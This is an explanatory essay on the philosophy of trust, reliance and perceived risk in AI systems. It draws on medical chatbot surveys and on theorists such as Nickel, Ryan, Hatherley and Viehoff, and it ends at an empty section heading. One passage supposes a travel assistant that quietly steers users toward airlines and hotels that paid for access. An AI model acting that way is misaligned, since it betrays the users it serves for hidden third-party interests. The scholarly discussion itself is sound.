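# Trust in AI systems and its effect on judgements of risk

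## What do trust, reliance and risk mean, and how are they connected?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study trust in AI systems. Their research concerns people who use a system's output without being able to check it themselves. Trust also matters to the study of risk, because deciding to trust a system can change how dangerous it seems. These researchers use the words "trust", "reliance" and "risk" in several senses, and some of their disagreements are about what the words mean.

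A medical example illustrates most of what "trust", "reliance" and "risk" have to cover. Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, had routine blood work in July 2025. Her doctor wrote that the tests were fine overall, but the report listed elevated carbon dioxide and a low anion gap (a measure of the balance of salts in the blood). Miller asked the doctor about both, and while she waited she put the results into Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Its answer contained nothing alarming, so she wasn't anxious during the wait. About four weeks later the doctor ordered repeat tests, which came back normal. KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* reports her story, along with a warning from Justin Honce, a neuroradiologist, that patients without medical training can find it very difficult to know when a chatbot has made a mistake.

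Many people are in Miller's position. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 20% said they use chatbots to help understand lab results and 34% said they use them for at least one health reason.

### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will perform as needed. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, describes this as working that supposition into one's plans. Miller relied on Claude's answer to the extent that she based her level of worry on it. People can rely on things without feeling warmly towards them, as they do with chairs and the weather, and they can rely on other people in the same way. The stock example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose walks were supposedly so punctual that his neighbours set their clocks by them.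 If Kant had overslept one morning, his neighbours would have had the wrong time but no reason to feel betrayed.

Trust is more than this, and philosophers disagree about how much more. In *Risk and Trust*, Nickel and Vaesen (2012) start from a deliberately neutral definition of trust as a disposition to rely willingly on a person or entity, within some domain, to do things that benefit or protect oneself. Someone who relies on another only because they are coerced or have no alternative does not trust them. A person who trusts has a further reason for relying, which concerns the qualities of the person or thing they rely on. By that test, much chatbot use may not involve trust. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 65% of people who had used AI for health information named speed as a major reason. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was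 as reliable as a health care provider's, and the same share said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

The words "within some domain" make trust a three-place relation, in which someone trusts a person or thing for some purpose. One might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. Miller could trust Claude to explain what an anion gap is without trusting it to rule out disease. She later told Scientific American, for *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* (2026), that she does not treat it as "a source of absolute truth". Most philosophers take this three-place form as basic, but Paul Faulkner does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports his view that plain trust in a person must come first, because an infant trusts its mother without having any particular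 task in mind.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the trusted party that make trust well placed. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) criticise research on AI for often conflating trust with trustworthiness. A widely used model from organisational research, by Mayer and colleagues, divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence towards the person who trusts, and integrity. People can withhold trust from a system that deserves it and give it to one that does not. This mismatch can lead to overreliance, which is accepting an output that is wrong, or underreliance, which is rejecting one that is right. Overreliance can be fatal. Scientific American describes a 75-year-old Seattle man who died of a treatable leukemia in December 2025, having reportedly refused treatment because of AI-generated evidence that wrongly suggested a rare complication.

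Trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do, so a survey can find one without the other. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults from late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, but 14% said the information had led them to skip a visit to a provider. So at least one in ten of these recent users skipped a visit because of information whose accuracy they did not strongly trust.

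### Distrust

In the same survey, 33% of recent users trusted AI health information, 34% distrusted it, and 33% did neither. People in the last group lacked trust without distrusting the information. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, argues that trust and distrust are contraries, meaning that nobody can both trust and distrust a person in the same matter, but one can easily do neither. D'Cruz gives the example of someone who has no evidence about how good their colleagues are at financial planning, and so neither trusts nor distrusts them to do it.

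Survey results depend on whether people can choose this middle ground. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI tools for physical health trusted them "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, about twice Gallup's figure. Gallup's middle option probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though the two polls also differ in other ways.

Distrust also implies an accusation, unlike merely not relying on someone. The philosopher Katherine Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them to do it, because they never committed to buying any. On Hawley's account, we distrust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it but do not rely on them to meet that commitment. D'Cruz thinks this makes doubts about competence hard to classify. Suppose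 a nephew fresh out of law school offers to represent his aunt in a difficult case, and she declines because he is too inexperienced. She may have no doubt about his commitment. Whether she distrusts him seems to depend on further details, such as whether she thinks he ought to know the limits of his expertise.

Some psychologists treat distrust as a separate dimension from trust, with its own causes and effects. Peters and Visser take this idea from Lewicki and colleagues (1998). On this view, trust grows from an expectation of benefit and distrust from an expectation of harm. Someone with low trust lacks hope and confidence, whereas someone with high distrust is wary and vigilant. A person could score high on both, pursuing the opportunities in a relationship while constantly watching for its dangers.

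There is some evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. The most common questionnaire on trust in automation has twelve statements, five of which express distrust, and researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add all twelve into a single number. Spain and colleagues analysed the answers and found support for two related factors rather than one. This is suggestive but not decisive, since answers to negatively worded questions tend to cluster together whatever the questions are about. McKnight and colleagues provide what seems to be stronger evidence. They found that among users of websites offering expert advice, a general disposition to distrust predicted high perceived risk better than a disposition to trust did. A single score running from trust to distrust would hide that difference. The two attitudes may also depend on different evidence. Duenas-Cid and Calzati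 (2023), in *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies*, cite work according to which trust can rest on nothing more than a lack of bad news, while a few targeted facts are enough to raise distrust. But their review also shows that much research still places the two on one continuum, and Peters and Visser concede that work on the two-dimensional view has mostly restated common sense instead of testing it.

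D'Cruz claims that trust and distrust exclude each other, but only towards one person on one matter. A relationship usually involves several matters, so the two can coexist within it. A patient may trust a chatbot to explain a test but distrust the company behind it with her records. Among people who had put personal medical information into an AI tool, 65% told KFF they were concerned about the privacy of that information.

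### Risk and perceived risk

In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists four other meanings in technical use: the cause of the bad event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. Nickel and Vaesen use the word for the possible harm, its probability, or its expected badness. Suppose that one in 200 abnormal blood results came from a serious illness. The risk to a patient with an abnormal result could then mean the illness, the 1 in 200 chance of having it, or that chance multiplied by some measure of how bad the illness would be.

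Many writers speak of uncertainty rather than risk when nobody can give a well-founded probability of a bad outcome. Nickel and Vaesen illustrate this with poker. A player can calculate the chance that a given hand will lose in a fair game, but not the chance that it will lose because the game is rigged. A patient reading a chatbot's answer mostly faces uncertainty, because she has no error rate for similar questions worded the way she worded hers.

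Perceived risk is how dangerous something seems to someone. It can be a feeling, such as fear, or a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the usual term, "risk perception", misleading because it refers to attitudes and expectations, not perception. These attitudes and expectations depend partly on things that a probability leaves out, such as whether the person feels in control.

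Miller's case contains two risks that are easy to confuse. Something might have been wrong with her blood, and Claude's account of it might have been mistaken. Claude's answer could affect how likely illness seemed to her, but not her blood itself. Her judgement could reasonably change only to the extent that she had reason to think the answer was correct.

### Two links between trust and risk

Nickel and Vaesen hold that any theory of trust should explain two apparent connections between trust and risk. One is that someone who evaluates and controls a risk personally has less need for trust. In their example, a client who wants a harbour dredged is thinking of hiring a firm called WDC. Dredging can expose living things to contaminants, and estimates of the danger are very uncertain. The client could study the probabilities, or could ask whether WDC has a good reputation to protect, whether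 regulators watch it, and whether it knows the right methods. Both inquiries help the client decide whether to rely on WDC for this job, and the client can turn to one when the other is inconclusive.

Precautions can also reduce the need for trust. If the client investigates WDC's whole history, chooses the methods, monitors each stage and takes out insurance, WDC still dredges the harbour, but the client depends on it for much less. An onlooker might fairly say that the client does not fully trust WDC, or at least no longer needs to.

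It is doubtful whether insurance belongs on that list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a person who trusts someone to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way with a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance. The first person seems to have stopped trusting, but the parent has not, because the insurance limits what the parent stands to lose without interfering with the teenager's driving. Trust therefore seems to compete with checking much more than with limiting losses. Checking is hard for lay users of medical chatbots.

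Higher stakes also make trust both more important and harder to justify. In one example, Q organises a protest group under a repressive government and will go to prison if the authorities discover it. She cannot run the group alone, so she has to tell other people about it. The danger makes her need for trustworthy people urgent, but it also makes them hard to identify.

Some of the reasons Nickel and Vaesen give for the difficulty come from Q's circumstances. Her recruits face prison too, so they have more reason to let her down than members of a protest group in a freer country, and she can rely only on unusually brave people. Such people have good reason to hide their sympathies, and government agents have good reason to pretend to share them.

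Another reason, more general and more disputed, is that high stakes may raise the standard that a belief has to meet, including Q's belief that a recruit will keep quiet. In one example, two neighbours, Hi and Lo, both remember that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. Little depends on whether it opens this Saturday for Lo, but Hi will lose his home if he cannot deposit his paycheck in time. Many epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) judge that Lo knows the bank will be open and Hi does not, although their evidence is identical. Other philosophers question both this intuition and what it would prove.

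People do reason this way about chatbots. In The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), Tamara Ruppart, a director in Los Angeles with a family history of breast cancer, says using a chatbot for health advice feels too risky, and she asks the doctors in her husband's family instead.

### Three conceptions of trust

Nickel and Vaesen sort theories of trust into three families, none of which fully explains both connections. They allow that researchers may need more than one family.

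On the betting view, trust is a calculated gamble on what another person will do. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people could rationally count on one another's cooperation only under a political authority strong enough to enforce it. Suppose Q is considering whether to invite Ron into her group. If he is trustworthy, the group gains a useful member, but if he isn't, she may go to prison. She has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss, and how to do so is a question for decision theory. The betting view explains the effect of stakes well. When little can go wrong, a modest chance of success is enough to justify reliance. Q has a great deal to lose, so she needs much better evidence about Ron to justify the bet.

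The betting view has trouble explaining why checking competes with trust. Take a client who has studied every dredging job in the region, mastered the science, bought insurance and drawn up a monitoring plan. On this view she has perfect grounds for trust, but most people would say that she has arranged things so that she does not need it. The political theorist Russell Hardin narrows the bet to a belief that the trusted person counts the truster's interests among his own. That makes trust more personal, but it is still a calculation, and more checking should still strengthen it. A defender could reply that needing trust less is not the same as trusting less, and that the well-informed client trusts WDC completely. This reply has some merit, and Nickel and Vaesen themselves hesitate between saying that trust decreases and saying that the need for it does.

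On the non-calculative view, trust is an alternative to calculating risks. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw it as a way of reducing complexity, since nobody can assess every danger they face in a day. A person who trusts acts as though some possible futures will not happen. The owner of a fruit stand who leaves it unattended, expecting strangers to pay, has not estimated the theft rate. Guido Möllering describes a leap of faith, and gives the example of patients who suspend rational considerations when they choose surgery. Trust therefore competes with checking, because on this view someone who starts to calculate is no longer trusting.

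The view that trust involves a leap beyond calculation has more trouble with the effect of stakes. Its defenders grant that trust becomes harder to justify by calculation as the stakes rise, but they hold that it doesn't need that kind of justification. If so, people's willingness to rely should not simply fall as the risk they perceive rises. The evidence is mixed. In laboratory games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, people sometimes cooperate without any calculated reason to. Das and Teng answer that these people are calculating unconsciously, which is hard to test because one can fit an unnoticed calculation to almost any choice. Pamela Hieronymi raises a more basic objection. She argues that to trust someone is to take a stand on whether they are trustworthy, so a person who trusts is committed to having sufficient reason to think them trustworthy.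 If she is right, someone who makes the leap while aware of serious and unaddressed dangers is doing something other than trusting.

On the moral view, which owes most to the philosopher Annette Baier, trust includes a normative expectation. Q believes that Ron ought to keep the group's secret, in addition to any prediction she makes about whether he will. If he talks, she will feel betrayed and blame him. In trusting him, she assumes that he can recognise what he owes her and act on it. If she is right, she has less to fear from Ron and can turn her attention to the police.

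This partly explains both connections. People often scrutinise someone while trust is forming and largely stop once it has formed, so continued surveillance is a sign that trust has failed or never formed. That fits the competition between trusting and checking, though it allows for a lot of checking early on. The effect of higher stakes depends on who the other person is. Psychologists have found that even time pressure makes people less likely to help a stranger, so a sense of duty offers little protection when Q recruits people she doesn't know. Danger may make family and close associates more likely to help, since their loyalty can come into play just when things get bad, and in that case higher stakes would make trust in them easier to justify. A chatbot has no family ties to its user, and philosophers dispute whether a machine can owe anyone anything.

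## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which helped inspire the European Union's AI Act. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) points out that if he is right, the European rules rest on a confusion. Both sides accept that people rely on AI systems, but they disagree about whether that reliance can also be trust.

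### The sceptical argument

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) lists five components of trust between people: confidence that someone will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to them, the possibility of betrayal, and a suitable motive. The motive is goodwill on some theories and a commitment to the relationship on others. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in AI systems, think them competent and be vulnerable to them, but he thinks betrayal and motive don't apply to AI systems as they do to people.

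In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley reaches the same conclusion from two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and he is relying on her to do it again next Monday. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, is confident that Dr. Smith, who has treated him for 15 years, can relieve a sudden increase in his pain. Both men rely on someone, but it sounds wrong to say that Stan trusts Jane. Hatherley thinks the difference is what Brendan expects of Dr. Smith, who should care about his interests and is obliged to try to help him.

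The argument has four steps:

1. To trust someone, as opposed to relying on them, is to expect them to act from goodwill, from concern for one's interests, or from an obligation that they can be blamed for breaking.
2. AI systems have no goodwill or concern, and nobody can sensibly blame them.
3. So people can rely on AI systems, but any trust they place in them is misplaced.
4. Talk of "trustworthy AI" therefore misdescribes the systems, and it may draw blame away from the people who build and use them.

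Ryan supports the claim about trust with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict good treatment, so they could trust him if trust were just a well-calculated prediction. Ryan thinks they plainly could not, and concludes that theories of trust as prediction are really theories of reliance. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but we don't expect them all to place their trust in the same way. Former enemies who sign a peace treaty may have to trust one another despite their records.

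Ryan argues that nothing matters to an entity that cannot consciously feel, so no AI system can be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it. Hatherley imagines a system whose wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death. People would look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would be misguided to blame the system. His larger worry is that if AI systems come to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment, doctors will have a duty to defer to them, and patients will then depend for the most important judgements on something they cannot trust. Both philosophers would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

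### Do the premises hold?

The contrast between Stan and Brendan doesn't show that goodwill or obligation turns reliance into trust, because the two cases also differ in other ways. Stan is watching Jane closely, whereas Brendan has presumably stopped checking on Dr. Smith. Dr. Smith also has a recognised job to do for Brendan, while Jane has none to do for Stan. The theory that trust consists in not checking can explain the contrast equally well, and so can the theory that it consists in relying on a thing to do its job. Both theories allow that machines can be trusted.

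Hatherley claims that AI systems fail every familiar philosophical account of trust. *Medical AI* (2024) disputes this, arguing that at least one account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) notes that people already speak of trusting themselves, animals and institutions, and of infants trusting their parents, and that no single set of conditions covers all these cases.

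Trust in institutions is a particular problem for Ryan because he accepts that it is possible. He says that eBay's users rely on the website but can trust the company. A company has no feelings of its own, so if people can trust it as a body, trust does not require a trustee that feels. The problem goes away if they are really trusting its staff, but Ryan discusses both readings without choosing between them. A company can certainly answer for its conduct, which suggests that the sceptical argument depends mostly on responsibility and rather little on emotion.

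*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust helps people overcome their vulnerability, but only if the trusted party is responsive to trust. Animals and institutions may be capable of this, but narrow AI systems (those built for specific tasks) are not. The paper concludes that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and take responsibility.

The premise about machines has become dated since 2020. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, and he describes any emotion a machine displays as a programmed response. This does not describe current chatbots well, because they learn most of their behaviour from data. A chatbot may well answer more carefully if a user says she is about to act on its answer, so a sceptic now has to explain why this is not responsiveness to trust. The natural explanation is that the output changes although nothing matters to the system.

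In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues stress that AI systems can depart from their users' goals and even from their developers' intentions, but still hold that they lack the motives and commitments of full moral agents. A few philosophers, including Georg Starke and colleagues, attribute intentions to machines in a weaker sense. That would make trust in AI possible, though such intentions fall far short of what Baier meant by goodwill. It is therefore still reasonable to think that AI systems have no goodwill and cannot bear blame, but the case for this now has to rest much more on views about consciousness and responsibility than on how the systems were built.

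### Trust as ceasing to check

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò accept that AI systems lack human motives but argue that people can still trust them. They distinguish three layers of trust. In simple trust, a person is willing to rely on a system for some goal and plans to do so without seeking more information about whether it can achieve that goal. For example, a doctor with a new diagnostic system at first pays attention to how well it performs and what kinds of mistake it makes. After enough trials, her beliefs about it settle and she stops updating them. She has then moved from merely relying on the system to trusting it. Reflective trust adds the belief that relying without checks is appropriate. Paradigmatic trust combines the two, so the doctor relies on the system without checking because her earlier assessment supported doing so.

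This account fits the observation that people check less when they trust more, and its criterion applies to machines as easily as to people. But it oddly implies that even Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. Some people also seem to trust someone and monitor them anyway. Nickel objects that simple trust is the doctor's attitude towards herself. She has decided that she need not check, and if that turns out to be unwise, she has only herself to blame. The account therefore leaves out anything the makers of the system might owe her.

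The layers are still useful for describing what lay users do. A patient who asks a chatbot about one set of blood results has no series of trials to judge it by. If she accepts its answer without checking it, she has simple trust, but she probably hasn't made the kind of assessment that would turn it into paradigmatic trust.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a broader account of trust, on which people can trust even a rope or the ground under their feet. On his account, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its part, and to set aside doubts about whether it will. A person who kept reconsidering whether the floor would hold could not get much done. Nguyen thinks the purpose of the attitude is to let people bring other people and things into their own agency.

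Nguyen's view explains why trust in technology can be dangerous, since a person who has stopped questioning a source of information is less likely to notice when it fails. The view also separates trust from obligation. A climber can trust a rope even though the rope owes the climber nothing, so the view does not explain what users are entitled to expect of an AI system.

### Trust as handing over a decision

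Nickel keeps the idea that trust involves a normative expectation, but he bases it on the machine's function. On his account, a doctor trusts an AI application when she is disposed to give it discretionary authority, meaning authority to settle questions that rules do not settle in advance. She does so because she predicts that it will do this well and holds that, given its function, it ought to, in the same sense that a kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils.

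Suppose a hospital installs a program that estimates each patient's risk of being readmitted within 30 days and displays it as a colour-coded score. A doctor used to decide which frail patients needed extra help by looking at a small amount of data and making her own observations. Now she goes largely by the score, so the program has taken over part of her professional discretion. She does not trust the program if she follows it only because she has no other option, or if she thinks it ought to work but doesn't let it affect her decisions.

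Nickel calls the program the object of a moral obligation but not the bearer. The people who designed and deployed it bear the obligation, and they owe it to the doctor because they invited her to hand over some of her judgement. This answers the worry that talk of trust lets makers escape responsibility, since on Nickel's account they take on the obligation by inviting trust.

Nickel proposes four questions for judging whether such trust is sound: what the doctor is letting the application decide, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether she has access to those reasons, and whether its authority has proper limits. Her trust can be unsound even if the application is accurate, for example if managers also use it to compare doctors' performance without her knowledge and she would object if she knew.

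Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that its function generates. They use this theory to explain why safety, fairness and explainability are so often listed as requirements for trustworthy AI. A sceptic will probably reply that these obligations are only design standards, which a simple appliance such as a kettle can also meet.

General-purpose chatbots pose a problem for both proposals. A readmission program has a specified job, and it is fairly clear what would count as failing at it. It is less clear whether interpreting blood tests is one of the functions of a chatbot that people also use to plan holidays and write code. A company could advertise its chatbot's medical knowledge in one place and disclaim medical advice in another. Anyone judging what the company owed a patient would first have to decide whether the advertisement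 or the disclaimer had set her expectations.

### Does AI need its own concept of trust?

Zanotti and colleagues think the debate has reached a stalemate. The two sides disagree about what trust means and which relationships count as trust, so neither can test its definition against agreed cases. Zanotti and colleagues start instead from what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful for. The requirements in the European guidelines include technical robustness, but also human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and attention to society's wellbeing. If "trustworthy" meant only "reliable", it would leave out most of these requirements.

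They propose two concepts of trust, one for trust between people and one for trust in AI. Both presuppose reliability but require something more, and both offer some assurance to someone who is vulnerable. When a colleague holds a rickety ladder, the climber's assurance comes from the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, the assurance comes from ethical constraints on how people design and use it, so the system can be trustworthy without having goodwill.

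Zanotti and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have simply changed the subject, and answer that the common core is large enough to justify using the same word. They also deny that they would need separate concepts of trust for elevators and thermostats, because AI systems are more autonomous and opaque, and are used in hospitals and courts, where mistakes matter a great deal. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, takes a similar middle position, rejecting both the complete dismissal of trust in AI and the use of frameworks meant for "genuine" trust. But sceptics could accept nearly all of this without calling it trust, since Ryan also wants AI systems to be safe and their makers accountable. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which word has better effects.

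Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, takes up exactly that question. He treats it as a problem of conceptual engineering, which asks what concept it would be best to have and not only what concept people have now. He proposes that a good concept of trust should do four things:

- distinguish trust from mere reliance;
- help to explain why people act and cooperate as they do;
- make sense of the emotions that follow when trust fails;
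- account for distrust as well as trust.

Viehoff compares theories that restrict trust to agents with theories like Nguyen's, and finds no clear winner. The first kind lets us single out cases where our trust might motivate someone, which only happens with agents, while the second lets us single out the things we have stopped questioning, which include machines. Both distinctions are useful. Goodwill helps explain cooperation, but so does the fact that people who stop monitoring one another can settle on a plan. Distrust can be a refusal to count on someone to meet a commitment, as Hawley thinks, or a persistent urge to check.

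This verdict assumes that everyone uses one concept of trust consistently. People might call a chatbot trustworthy because they have stopped checking it, and then come to think it means well. Viehoff accepts that this could happen, but he thinks sceptics have overlooked a drawback of their own view. If AI systems are not the kind of thing people can trust, people cannot distrust them either, and a wary user can say only that she would rather not rely on them. Viehoff wants people to have a stronger way of objecting to technology that large companies more or less force on them. He admits that his argument depends on effects of language that are hard to predict. Sceptics can also easily reply that people can distrust the companies.

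### Trust in the makers

Perhaps all trust in AI is really trust in the people behind it. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argued that trust can extend over a whole network of people and machines, and gave the example of an airline passenger who resents the airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan objects that if the passenger resents the airline as a whole, her resentment gives no reason to think that she trusted its software.

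Nickel is open to the idea that trust in AI reduces to trust in its makers, but he sees difficulties with it. A doctor who uses an AI application usually doesn't know who made it. She relies on its outputs, not on anything the makers have told her, and good engineers can build a bad application. Nickel answers that she trusts the makers through the application, much as a listener may form a view of a composer she has never met by hearing the music. He also imagines someone quarantined at home who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. Viehoff thinks this kind of view is unstable. If a user whose phone fails is right to feel betrayed by the engineers, she seems to have trusted the engineers, not the phone.

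Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research and so for a developer of AI assistants, treat the assistant and its developer as separate objects of trust. On their account, justified trust in either depends on competence and alignment. A competent assistant can do what it is supposed to do, and an aligned one fits its users' values and interests. Developers need the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to make it serve its users. In the sense that matters in practice, a user's trust is justified when her evidence gives her good reason to believe that the assistant and developer meet these conditions.

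Competence and alignment can fail separately. A medical assistant trained on a web forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses might give convincing but unsafe advice, even if its developer meant well. A highly capable travel assistant might favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to the user. This assistant would be doing what its developer wants, and tests of its competence would not reveal the problem. Manzini and colleagues therefore look for evidence in the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices, and third-party oversight.

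They accept that it would be a mistake to trust AI systems on the assumption that the systems have motives. They still speak of trust because complex, opaque and partly autonomous systems leave their users uncertain, and uncertainty is part of trust between people. This is the weakest part of their case, since the weather is also complex and uncertain, and farmers rely on it without trusting it. Still, the test of competence and alignment does not depend on the word "trust", and a sceptic could use it to judge when reliance is warranted.

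Some recent work looks beyond developers. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, extend the word "trust" to machines by analogy, but they assign trustworthiness to a network in which humans still play a fundamental role, not to the machine alone. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that public trust in these systems depends on political figures, media organisations, universities and government bodies, and that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must therefore first restore trust in democratic institutions. This may well be true of public opinion, but it helps an individual less. A patient deciding whether to believe an AI system's answer about her blood can't do much with advice to consider the whole information environment, and a network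 is hard to hold to account.

### Betrayal, blame and reliability

Durán and Pozzi (2025) organise their survey of the field, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, around the formula that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. They think philosophers have modelled trust too closely on human emotions. They see compelling arguments for an account of trust designed with AI in mind, but find notable shortcomings in the existing ones.

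The sceptics' strongest argument concerns betrayal. Tavani imagines that a self-driving car's robot chauffeur refuses to go through a red light when his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. He feels let down, but he concedes that the robot did not betray him, because its programming left it no freedom to do anything else. Viehoff replies that even between people, a failure of trust need not involve betrayal in the full sense. A student who misses an online appointment annoys the teacher but hardly betrays them. He suggests that failures of trust all involve the sudden reversal of something one had taken for granted, which a violinist also experiences when a bow fails in the middle of a concert. This explains the violinist's shock but not resentment, since the violinist has nobody to resent unless someone made the bow badly. If betrayal is the kind of wrong that calls for an apology, current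 AI systems probably cannot commit it, though their makers can.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for what it does. Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a carmaker to blame the car's autonomy for a crash caused by a fault in its self-driving system, and he fears that talk of trustworthy AI makes such excuses easier. There is little evidence on whether it does. Viehoff cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought they could judge AI systems in terms of trust were no more likely to hold the systems fully responsible. He also cites findings that young adults attribute agency and responsibility to seemingly autonomous technology more readily than older people do, which could become a problem whichever word people use. Nickel suspects that responsibility gets lost simply because so many people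 design, deploy and maintain these systems. If so, clear liability rules would help more than giving up the word "trust", which would make little difference.

AI systems can also affect trust between people. Durán and Pozzi describe NarxCare, whose algorithms score American patients on their risk of misusing pain medication. A doctor who sees a high score may stop believing what a patient says about her pain. If the score is wrong, the patient suffers even though she never relied on the system.

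Whether reliability alone is enough depends on how one measures it. Zanotti and colleagues argue that it is not enough, and point to systems for detecting skin cancer. In tests these often match or outperform doctors, but some have done significantly worse on dark skin. The example supports their view less than it seems to, because a system that misses cancers in dark-skinned patients is unreliable for those patients, and measuring error rates separately for each group would show this. Durán has defended computational reliabilism, the view that people can have good grounds for accepting an opaque system's output if there are enough indicators of its reliability, such as technical robustness and fit with scientific practice. For a narrow question, such as whether a mole is malignant, those grounds may be most of what a patient needs.

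Reliability is not enough when the maker's interests can change how the system behaves. The travel assistant is perfectly reliable by its developer's standards, and Potter's employer will presumably treat his staff well only while the sanctions last. A good record supports a prediction only while whatever produced it stays in place, and knowing people's motives helps us judge how long that will be. Developers can update an AI system after people have come to rely on it, so judging how long its record will hold depends partly on the developers' incentives and the outside checks on them. A patient who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot still has reason to care who controls the next version.

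## Is trusting a decision, and when is it a rational one?

People often have to act on an AI system's answer, or ignore it, before they have settled whether the system deserves trust. They may say they have decided to trust it, but philosophers disagree about whether trusting is something a person can decide to do. The disagreement matters in practice because decisions and beliefs need different kinds of reasons. For example, saving an afternoon's work is a good reason to use a summary, but not to believe it is accurate.

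### Deciding to trust

The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1994 that people can decide to trust. One of his examples is the trust circle, a drama-class exercise in which a student stands inside a ring of classmates, spins with her eyes closed until she is disoriented, and falls backwards for them to catch her. As she considers whether to let herself fall, she feels that she is deciding whether to trust them, and Holton accepts that she is. She can trust them even if she is very unsure that they will catch her, because she relies on them as responsible people who would wrong her by letting her drop. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* quotes another of his cases, in which a shopkeeper learns that a new employee has just been convicted of petty theft and must choose whether to trust him with the till.

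Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, replies that the student in the circle could be doing either of two things. She might consider whether her classmates will catch her and conclude that they will. She then trusts them, and any fear she still feels is irrational by her own judgement. Or she might remain in doubt and fall anyway, because refusing would hurt their feelings or spoil the exercise. In that case her fear is reasonable, since it matches her assessment of the danger. Hieronymi calls this second case "entrusting" and thinks it falls short of full trust.

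Hieronymi supports the distinction partly by considering how the other person would see it. Two people agree to meet for dinner. One then learns that the other's friends are holding a celebration that evening and begins to doubt that the other will come, but goes to the restaurant anyway. The other person turns up and hears the whole story. Hieronymi thinks that person could fairly complain about the doubt instead of being touched by the decision to "trust".

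The distinction matters most when trusting someone means believing what they say. An accused friend who asks you to trust that she is innocent wants you to believe her. You could act as if she were innocent without believing it, but that isn't what she asked for. Holton thinks you can decide to trust her to speak sincerely and knowledgeably, and that belief will follow. Hieronymi objects that such a belief would be unstable. If you realised that you believed her only for the sake of the friendship, you would see that you had no grounds for the belief and, if rational, would lose it.

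The obvious objection to Hieronymi is that people do use the word "trust" as Holton does. We say that someone who tells a dangerous secret to a friend he doubts has trusted that friend a great deal. Hieronymi accepts this as one sense of the word, in which trust grows with what one puts at risk, but in her stricter sense it grows with one's confidence in the person. We arguably need not choose between the two senses here, because in either one the benefits of believing something are not evidence for it.

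That point applies to machines even if they cannot be trusted in the full sense. Using a chatbot often resembles the case of the accused friend more than the trust circle, because accepting an answer usually means believing it. A patient who reads a reassuring answer can decide not to phone her doctor, but she can't decide to be convinced by it just because waiting for the doctor is unpleasant. Speed, a common reason for asking chatbots about health, can justify consulting one but not believing its answer. People do drift into believing what is convenient, and Hieronymi allows that we can cause ourselves to believe things in this way. But she claims that nobody who saw clearly how the belief arose could rationally keep it.

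### Trusting someone to make them trustworthy

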